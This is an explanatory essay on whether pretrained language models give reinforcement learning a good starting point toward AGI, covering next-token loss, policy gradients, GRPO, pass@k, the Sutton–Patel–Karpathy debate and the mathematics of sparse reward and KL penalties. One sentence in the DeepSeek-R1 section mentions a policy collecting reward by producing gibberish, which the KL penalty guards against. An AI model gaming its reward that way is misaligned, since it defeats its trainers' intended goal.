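# Are pretrained language models a good starting point for reinforcement learning toward AGI?

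## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and what a prior is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are built around such a network, which companies train in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces answers or actions, receives a numerical score for them, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

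Researchers disagree about whether this recipe can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Much of the disagreement is about whether pretraining gives reinforcement learning a good starting point, or "prior". The word has at least three meanings in this argument, and distinguishing them requires a little technical background.

### Predicting the next token

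A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. During pretraining, a program feeds the network a passage, compares its predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but nobody has yet rewarded it for being right or helpful.

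The network's error on a single token is its loss:

loss = −log p(next token)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining consists of reducing this average.

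The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the text. If that token is "chocolate", putting probability on "cocoa" instead raises the loss as much as putting it on "gravel". The loss is also calculated the same way whether the text is true or false, so a network can lower it by learning common human mistakes as well as grammar, facts and arithmetic.

OpenAI has released loss figures for its own base models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric-mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training, so the figures do not carry over to novels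 or news. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which means training a predictor on a very large corpus. Raschka cautions that the loss measures prediction, not success at a task, although the two have gone together surprisingly well so far.

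### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is older than language models and does not need text. A learner repeatedly takes an action in some situation, receives a reward (a number) and ends up in a new situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its weights to increase the expected total reward.

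The basic method is the policy gradient. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it in this form:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s at step t. R is the total reward for the whole episode, and E is an average over episodes that the current policy generates. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more probable. The policy acts for an episode, and the update then makes every action in it more probable in proportion to the total reward. The rules of the environment drop out of the derivation because they do not depend on the weights, so the learner can improve by trying actions, without a formula for how the environment responds.

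As a toy example of the update, suppose a policy chooses between two buttons and gets a reward of 1 for pressing the left one and 0 for pressing the right one. The policy has a single weight w, and the probability of pressing left is 1/(1 + e^−w). This probability starts at 0.2, so w is −1.39. If the policy presses left, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a step size of 1, the weight rises to −0.59 and the probability of pressing left rises to 0.36. If the policy presses right, the reward is zero and the weight doesn't change, so a policy that never pressed left would never improve.

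Practitioners usually replace the raw reward with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the update, but it makes the estimates much less noisy. It also lowers the probability of a below-average action, whereas a raw reward of zero would leave that probability unchanged.

### The same update on a language model

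Applying this to text only requires relabeling the parts, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The policy is the language model itself, since it computes a distribution over next tokens. The reward normally arrives once, after the complete answer, which provides little feedback for so many decisions. According to the paper, a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier successes such as Go and StarCraft.

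In preference tuning, the reward comes from a second network trained on human comparisons. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward in the usual version as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the reasoning.

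The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, began with a base model and skipped the customary intermediate step of training on human-written demonstrations. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. Take a maths problem and sample 16 answers from the current model.
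2. Check each final answer with a rule. For programming problems, run the code against test cases.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage, and lower it in the others.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the second reward that the team gave for correct formatting. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

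The method is crude because it gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, including the tokens of a false start that the model later abandoned. Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Guo and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Such penalties are common and help prevent a policy from collecting reward by producing gibberish. This one constrained the model only loosely, because the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

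### What a model can find in k tries

That rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is in pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Researchers also want to know what a model could find if it had more attempts. For this they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula:

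pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, its pass@16 is about 15% and its pass@256 is about 92%. The model is almost useless to someone who asks the question once, but a training procedure that samples thousands of answers will get many correct ones and can train the model to produce them more often.

Two models with the same pass@1 on a set of problems can have very different pass@k. If one model solves every problem a quarter of the time, and another solves half of the problems half of the time and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 25%. At k = 100, the first solves practically every problem, while the second solves only half. Verma describes the contrast between the two measures as capability versus reliability.

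The comparison tests what reinforcement learning has done to a model. Training has sharpened the model if it only increases the frequency of answers the base model could already find, and expanded it if the trained model solves problems that the base model would miss even with many samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. In mathematics, a faulty argument sometimes reaches the right number, and this becomes more likely as k grows. With an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, so "could find" is only meaningful for a practical number of samples.

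### Imitation and experience

Pretraining and policy-gradient reinforcement learning both compute how to change the weights to make a token more probable. Pretraining applies this change to tokens from human-written text and weights them all equally. Reinforcement learning uses tokens the model generated, and the reward determines the size of the change and whether it is applied or reversed.

Imitation learning means learning to reproduce what a demonstrator did, and pretraining on human text is a very large case of it. Experiential learning means learning from the consequences of one's own actions. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, described imitation data as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He described experience as a stream of sensation, action and reward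 that continues throughout a learner's life. The learner's knowledge is about what will happen in that stream if it takes a given action, and which events follow which. It can check this knowledge against what happens next.

The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero falls somewhere between the two. In the second stage, the model learned from its own answers and their consequences, if a checker's verdict counts as a consequence. But it started from weights trained by imitation, and it stopped learning when the training run ended.

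### Three meanings of "prior"

In statistics a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Discussions of language models have stretched the word to cover the following:

- **Starting weights.** Training has to begin somewhere, and a good set of weights is one from which a modest amount of further training reaches the goal.
- **A search distribution.** The base model's probabilities determine which answers reinforcement learning will try, and so which ones it can reward. How much probability falls on good answers is the model's coverage.
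- **A belief about what is true.** A belief can be right or wrong, and experience can correct it. Sutton uses the word this way, for "a hint or an initial belief about what the truth is", and he denies that language models have a prior of this kind.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Clay and colleagues took several small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rewarded them for producing one film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Qwen2-7B produced the line in 3.5% of samples before reinforcement learning and in 99.9% afterwards. The newer Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, earned no reward, and still never produced it after training.

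Qwen3-8B was a serviceable starting point, but it needed a round of imitation first because its original weights were useless as a search distribution for this particular reward. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on a mix of film quotations, a fifth of which were the target line. The copy then produced the line 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 100%.

The line is also a misquotation, because in *Forrest Gump* life "was" like a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B already tended to produce the popular version, which made it an excellent search distribution for the experiment. But if we treat that tendency as a belief about what the character says, the belief is wrong, and the reward led the model to produce the misquotation nearly every time.

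Patel asked Sutton whether pretrained language models provide a "good prior" for reinforcement learning. On the view he described, imitation gives models reasonable ways to approach problems, so they get answers right some of the time, and developers can then train them on experience.

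## The case for starting from a language model and the case against

Sutton said no. The view he rejected also assumes, though Patel did not state this in his question, that a policy acting at random almost never earns a reward on a hard task. If that is true, and imitation gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on, pretraining is a workable first stage for a general agent. If nothing else could provide those successes, it is also necessary.

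### Why begin with imitation

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, ran into the problem of random policies himself. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that much of the field was then training agents to play games. Karpathy doubted that games would lead to AGI and wanted something more like an accountant. In the Universe project, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Such an agent starts by pressing keys and clicking at random, so it almost never does anything worth rewarding. "Your reward is too sparse and you just won't learn," he said. He now thinks OpenAI started the project far too early.

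Karpathy attributed the failure both to sparse reward and to the network's lack of a useful representation of what it was looking at. A network with random weights has to learn what a menu or a search box is from the same sparse reward that has to teach it the task. Companies now train computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model has to come first.

One failed project is weak evidence for a general rule, especially as OpenAI had far less computing power then than it has now. There is better evidence that imitation fixes the problem. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel cites models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole applications after training by reward. He asserts, with little argument, that nobody could have trained a model to do these things from random weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero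 is at least consistent with his claim, since its base model already gave some correct answers for training to reinforce.

Patel also claims that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the real token. But the updates differ in size. If a model earned 1 for guessing the next token and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be p, the probability it gives to the right token, and its average policy-gradient update would be p · ∇ log p. Pretraining's update is ∇ log p, which is 10,000 times as large when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10,000. Imitation can come first because the text supplies the right token every time, whereas a learner that depends on reward has to find it by chance.

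Karpathy thinks pretraining does two separate things. It gives the network knowledge, and by fitting the patterns in text, the network also develops general procedures, such as the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that equips an animal's brain before birth.

The argument so far shows that a learner facing hard tasks needs some head start and that human text has provided one. It doesn't show that pretraining is necessary, because the head start might come from another source, such as a course of easier artificial tasks. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls pretraining "one candidate solution to the cold start problem".

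Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Both are finite, but no society could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants, so using a cheap and plentiful fuel on the way was not a mistake. This is a fair answer to the objection that text will run out. But the analogy also depends on the intermediate step leaving you well placed for the next one, which is the point in dispute. An oil-powered factory can make solar panels, but Sutton and Patel disagree about whether weights trained by imitation can become a good experiential learner.

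### What would the prior be about?

Sutton denies that language models have prior knowledge because he thinks they lack a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so the learner can check a hint about which action is right by trying it. He told Patel that next-token prediction provides no such standard for what is right or wrong to say. On his view, the model therefore can't have prior knowledge of the right thing to say, because there isn't one.

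Patel suggested that next-token prediction is itself the goal. Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, and a goal has to involve changing something in the world. He seems right about pretraining, but defenders of pretraining can accept this point. Patel soon gave a better reply, which was that the second stage, reinforcement learning, supplies the goal. A model that developers reward for solving Olympiad problems has the goal of getting them right. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

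That concession removes most of the objection's force. A base model can be a useful search distribution whether or not its probabilities represent beliefs about what is right. The two-button policy started with no information about which button gave a reward, and it could still learn. Patel's essay compares Sutton's complaint to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because we want to serve it cold.

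A narrower worry about ground truth remains, concerning the rewards used after pretraining. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish rewards that measure consequences from rewards that express a person's judgement in advance. (David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and was central to its Go-playing program AlphaGo.) An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, whereas a person who eats the cake and says it was good is part of the environment and is reporting a consequence. An agent that learns from the expert can't discover a recipe the expert underrates, so the expert's judgement limits its performance.

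This is a good argument against relying on preference tuning. It applies much less to unit tests and proof checkers, which an odd-looking solution can still pass. In his charitable restatement of Sutton's case, Patel adds that people still build the environments and choose which skills to reward. That is true, but a laboratory could change its rewards and environments and still start from a pretrained model.

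### Predicting people and predicting the world

In Sutton's view, an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that keeps track of the present situation, and a transition model that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Patel opened by asserting that language models have the best world models anyone has built. Sutton disagreed with nearly all of this, saying that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

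When Patel pointed out that you can ask a model how a user will probably respond, Sutton said that its answer wouldn't be a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised or change if the user responded differently. He also said that next-token prediction isn't prediction of the world, because the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action.

Sutton makes two complaints, one about what the network learns and one about whether it corrects itself. He overstates the first. The next token is an action when a chatbot is composing its own reply, but the text used in pretraining also includes other people's replies and the output that a computer printed after someone typed a command. A network that predicts those tokens well has learned something about the consequences of actions, though only second-hand. People chose those commands for their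 own reasons and recorded only some of the results, so the text contains little about actions that nobody tried, which an agent with unusual plans needs to know about.

Sutton's own example of a good transition model weakens the complaint. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, which 胡 (2026) reported for a Chinese news site in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he criticised the fashion for building world models as low-level physics simulators. He said a model should answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" It is hard to think of a richer source for answering such questions than human writing, which is full of people describing how jobs they took turned out.

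Sutton's reply, which he gave Patel in a related context, is that an agent can learn from text what people like on average, but an assistant has to learn what its own colleagues and clients like. The world is too big for anyone to supply all of that in advance, an idea he and his students call the big world hypothesis. This is a strong argument that an agent must keep learning after training, but it doesn't show that knowledge of average people is a bad starting point.

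Patel notes that a model can correct itself by changing its approach halfway through a problem, but he accepts that today's systems lack the rapid, lasting learning from the environment that animals have. He suspects that a fairly simple addition could supply it, such as a tool that lets a model request its own fine-tuning, though he describes himself as "genuinely agnostic" about whether this would work. He also expects a model of people to make a true world model easier to learn, but Sutton does not. Neither offered an experiment to test this.

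Sutton later widened the complaint to the whole field. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he said that no system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. One counterexample is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned a model of board games and planned with it, and which Sutton's own paper with Silver cites. On the podcast, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at Oak Lab, immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself.

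### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's best-known objection, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is based on a pattern he saw repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and the program improves. Progress then levels off, and an approach that makes better use of growing computing power, through search or learning, eventually overtakes the program.

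The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks.

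Sutton's reasons why human knowledge holds research back are mostly about researchers. They have limited time, they become attached to their approach, and they build complicated methods that are harder to scale. He wrote that using human knowledge and using scalable methods "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". Six years later, he told Patel that starting with human knowledge and then doing the scalable thing doesn't have to be bad, but has always turned out badly because people get locked in. He added that this psychological explanation was speculation.

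The lesson seems to favour language models. In most of the essay's losing cases, people wrote their knowledge into a program by hand, whereas a language model learns even grammar from data, using enormous amounts of computation. The speech example also supports using language models. Sutton credits the success of deep learning there partly to "learning on huge training sets", and those sets consisted largely of people talking and other people's transcripts.

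Sutton has some sympathy with this reading. In 2025 he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, and later, on the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said they are both a positive and a negative example. In his view, they made it possible to scale up enormously with computation, but they rely on the internet, which is finite, and that reliance could eventually hold them back.

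So the objection depends heavily on a limit to the data, and its supporters have been too confident about that limit at least once. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress driven solely by supervised learning from human data was "demonstrably slowing". But figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed in 2026 showed OpenAI's pretraining loss falling several times faster than before. This is evidence against a plateau, but it is not conclusive, because it covers only one company's loss on its own code and the gains may not have come from more human text.

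The industry has responded to a shortage of text partly by using synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". Javed thinks so because somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation this way, you would have to find experts who already understand the problem well enough to generate the right examples. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. His interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it takes to build that simulation and repair it whenever it fails to match the road. He would rather the agent learned its own simulator and fixed it from experience.

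This seems right about drones, but it is less convincing about mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can sort good data from bad without an expert.

Patel's version of the historical objection depends less on data. He takes the lesson to be that researchers should find techniques that use computation effectively. Companies use most of a language model's computation to run it for users, and the model learns nothing from that use. This seems a better criticism than the one about running out of text, but it applies to freezing the model rather than to pretraining it.

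Karpathy agrees with much of Sutton's criticism of language models. People write the training text, curate the fine-tuning examples, and tune the mix of reinforcement learning environments. But he doubts that there is an alternative without this human involvement. The usual evidence that there could be is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy calls Go "a harder version of tic tac toe" and thinks it is too simple and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world. He treats the bitter lesson as an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach, and attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his own view.

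Javed adds a commercial version of lock-in. Any new approach will perform worse than language models at first, and a laboratory with a product to sell can't accept that drop in performance. If this is correct, as it may well be, the big laboratories will be slow to adopt a better method when one appears. But that has no bearing on whether their models' weights would be a poor place to start.

### Concepts the agent did not discover

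The remaining objection is the one that most directly concerns the weights. As far as I̶ a single argument can be assembled from what the critics have written and said, it goes like this:

1. A general intelligence has to form new abstractions as well as use existing ones.
2. Human text is full of finished abstractions and mostly leaves out the experience that produced them.
3. A network trained on that text comes to lean on those abstractions, including the mistaken ones.
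4. Later reinforcement learning explores close to what the network already does, so it doesn't undo the habit.
5. An agent that built its abstractions from simple experience would therefore overtake it.

None of the people below holds all of this.

Sutton thinks an agent should learn about its world while running, as a baby does, from actions, observations and reward alone. In Shanghai, 胡 reports, he said that even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are features of one particular world, and that researchers should leave the agent to discover them. His proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), has the agent pick out features of its situation and set itself the problem of bringing each one about. It keeps the resulting skills and uses them to plan in large jumps. Abstraction, in his sense, lets an agent think about flying to another city without thinking about each muscle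 movement on the way. Sutton admitted that nobody can fully implement this design yet, and said AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

He doesn't supply the middle step of the argument. The closing lines of *The Bitter Lesson* give a different reason for leaving our discoveries out, which is that putting them in "only makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". It is harder for us to see because a researcher who studies a system full of human concepts will learn little about where concepts come from. That could be true even if the system itself were learning perfectly well.

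Javed emphasizes the need for new abstractions. He told Sequoia Capital that elite athletes have concepts for very specific things they do, which nobody taught them. They have odd private terms for some of these concepts and no word for others. He says the ability to invent such abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing in our current systems". He doesn't object to artificial agents inheriting other people's concepts as well, and wants them to encounter human culture and learn from it as part of their experience.

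Silver wants AI to get past human knowledge. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports him telling an audience in Heidelberg that supplying what people already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, describes the company's aim as learning beyond the limits of human-generated data. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, attributes to reinforcement learning "purists such as Silver" the stronger view that AI must throw human knowledge away. That wording is Kahn's; in the podcast remarks Kahn quotes, Silver says only that he wants to go beyond what humans know.

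His paper with Sutton does contain the worry about inherited mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. But he and Sutton also argue that an agent that can run experiments and observe the results can test its inherited assumptions and overturn them, much as scientists did. On this account, inherited error is a reason to add experience, not a reason to start without a pretrained model.

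Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*. They call pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it helps exploration at first, but its bias may hinder exploration later. They argue that most text records answers without the reasoning behind them. A model that sees many lines like "3 × 4 = 12" can reduce its loss by memorising products or exploiting superficial regularities. A line such as "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" gives it a better chance of learning how multiplication works. They point to models that keep counting from zero in Python after a user has told them to count from one.

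Han and colleagues suspect that such habits leave a network in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. Penalties that keep the model near its starting point would then make escape harder. They present this as a hypothesis, and they tested it on a small Go board, which is quite different from language. They also consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, so they propose training a network by reward on simple artificial tasks with few symbols and gradually enlarging the vocabulary. Those tasks would supply a different prior, so Han and colleagues accept the main premise of Patel's argument.

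Karpathy, speaking to Patel, defends pretraining but supports the claim that models lean on old knowledge. He thinks the knowledge a network picks up is "probably holding back the neural networks overall", because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task departs from what is common on the internet. While he was writing a small program for training chatbots, the coding models of late 2025 kept trying to insert a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. Those models are now about a year old, so his example is better evidence of the kind of failure than of how often it happens today. He would still pretrain first, but then strip out much of the memory and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the procedures for thinking.

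Patel replies that people inherit nearly everything too, including their language, their legal system and most of the knowledge behind their phones. Javed's own account of scientific revolutions fits this fairly well. He says the person who makes the breakthrough has accumulated the existing knowledge and then builds new abstractions from experience. Einstein started from other people's physics and still replaced some of its concepts, so inheriting concepts can't by itself prevent anyone from replacing them.

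The comparison with people may still fail on the point the argument depends on. Karpathy observes that humans are bad at memorising and so have to look for general patterns, whereas a network can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. A network might therefore inherit the same ideas as a physics student but apply them much less flexibly. This can't be settled by arguments from the history of science and has to be studied in trained networks.

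### What "dead end" could mean

The phrase "dead end" comes from the title Patel gave his interview with Sutton. People use it for at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

One claim is that language models cannot reach AGI, and Sutton comes close to making it. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps 20% or a quarter of intelligence, and he ridiculed the idea of PhD-level expertise in something that no longer learns. That ridicule is in tension with the groundbreaking mathematics that models have since begun to produce. Writing with Silver, he is more careful, saying that imitation "in isolation" probably can't achieve superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. These criticisms apply to imitation alone or to networks whose weights never change, so a system that began as a language model and kept learning could escape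 them all.

A weaker claim is that language models will reach AGI, but later than another approach would. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to be much more scalable, which suggests a similar view. But no one in this exchange compares when each approach would reach AGI, which the claim requires, and Javed expects his own approach to look worse before it looks better.

The claim that language models may reach AGI and then be superseded has the widest support, because Patel accepts it. When he asks himself whether a method that starts with no knowledge will eventually outperform the best systems trained until then, he answers "probably yes". If language models do reach AGI first, he expects the successors they build to follow Sutton's vision. In that scenario, the language model is useful for building its successors, but they need not start from its weights.

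The most important claim for choosing a starting point is that pretraining does lasting damage, so a learner would do better without it. Han and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about reasoning. Karpathy reads Sutton as holding a version of it, in which the approach is "tainted with human bias and fundamentally off course" even when pretraining is only an initialisation. Sutton himself is less definite. He told Patel that language models start "in the wrong place", but also that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad. Patel disagrees that pretraining does lasting damage. He points out that AlphaGo was superhuman despite training on human games, and he thinks that at sufficient scale human data just stops helping much.

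By 2026 the critics were conceding a good deal. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning when people use it. Silver and Sutton had already written in their paper of "building on today's strong foundations". Their leading example of learning from experience, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

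Javed's one condition was that the model be trained with Oak Lab's algorithms from the beginning. He doesn't think anyone could simply continue training an existing language model with them, because they learn how fast each weight should change at the same time as they learn the weights. That would mean training a new foundation model. Javed gave no sign that it would have to be trained without human text, and that isn't obviously necessary.

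Sutton accepts starting a new agent from a trained network. He expects future robots to begin as copies of earlier robots and keep learning from there, which he told Patel would be a huge saving and much more important than learning from people. Like an agent that starts from a language model, a copied robot begins with concepts it didn't discover. But the earlier robot learned those concepts by acting and could check them against what happened, so Sutton's objection depends on where the starting weights come from and whether they can still change.

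## The mathematics of sparse reward and a good starting point

Every argument for pretraining relies on the premise that a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. This is nearly true when reward is the only training signal. How much it matters depends on how rarely a given policy succeeds, which we can calculate.

### Waiting for a success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.02 that is 50 attempts, which costs a laboratory almost nothing.

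A network with random weights does much worse. Suppose it guesses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the only correct answer is four tokens long. Its chance of success is (1/50,000)⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even for an answer this short, getting the first reward would take about 200 years on average at a billion guesses per second. A simpler environment would help a lot, since a new learner doesn't have to start with 50,000 options. With ten symbols, a random four-symbol guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which is why Han and colleagues wanted to begin with a small vocabulary.

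GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group. All G answers in a group are correct with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group teaches anything is therefore:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success probability p | Expected attempts to first success | Groups of 8 that carry a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 15% |
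| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and puts the share of wasted groups at about half when a program picks training problems uniformly. The other groups can carry a strong signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, with k correct answers out of G, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. One success in eight gives 0.33, against a maximum of 0.5 for an even split. So the problem with a small p is mostly the wait for a group that contains a success.

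A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 per attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group 85% of the time, so eight failures don't show that the problem is hopeless. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) estimates that after eight failures out of eight, the next group will still have an average reward spread of about 0.06. But when p is so small that even the largest practical number of samples is unlikely to include a success, training on that problem stops. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model sharpens on easy problems while learning nothing from hard ones.

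If a model's samples earn reward with probability p, it needs 1/p samples on average to get its first reward, and that number must be within the sampling budget. Requiring only that p be nonzero rules out almost nothing, because a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero.

### The best a penalised learner can do

The penalty that many developers charge for drifting away from the base model imposes a separate limit. The usual penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that the new policy π gives, where π₀ is the base model. For a single problem, training tries to maximise

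Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

while keeping the probabilities summed to 1. Differentiating with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ for that constraint, gives:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, they only affect the overall scale, and the solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the base model with each answer reweighted by its reward.

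If the starting success rate p is 0.02, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.2, then exp(1/0.2) is about 148.4. Correct answers get a total weight of 0.02 × 148.4 ≈ 2.97 and wrong ones keep 0.98, so the success rate rises to 2.97/3.95, or about 75%. Training multiplies the odds of success by about 148. If p is 0, the odds stay at 0 whatever the reward.

This is the most exact statement of the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution. It also implies that correct answers keep their relative frequencies from the base model. If the base model writes a conventional proof a thousand times as often as an original one, so does the optimal penalised policy, unless the reward favours originality.

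However, the formula describes only where training would end if it worked perfectly, and leaves out the search for the answer. With β at about 0.0225, the optimum for the random four-token guesser is also a success rate of around 75%, but the guesser would still need those 200 years to find the answer.

The limit also disappears without the penalty. Any policy that always succeeds is then optimal, and the base model matters only because it sets where the search begins. Okonkwo and colleagues trained without a penalty. Guo and colleagues kept one but regularly updated its reference copy, which allows the gains to compound. With β = 1, an ideal round of training multiplies the odds of success by only 2.7, but five rounds, each with a new reference, multiply them by 148.

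Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that ordinary policy gradients can fail to make use of a good starting point, which is a reason to move the reference rather than drop it. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 5% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) 25% of the time. If each answer has its own logit, one exact gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.68 to 0.73. But the probability of the best answer falls from 5% to 4.7%, because the decent answer is more common and its logit rises faster.

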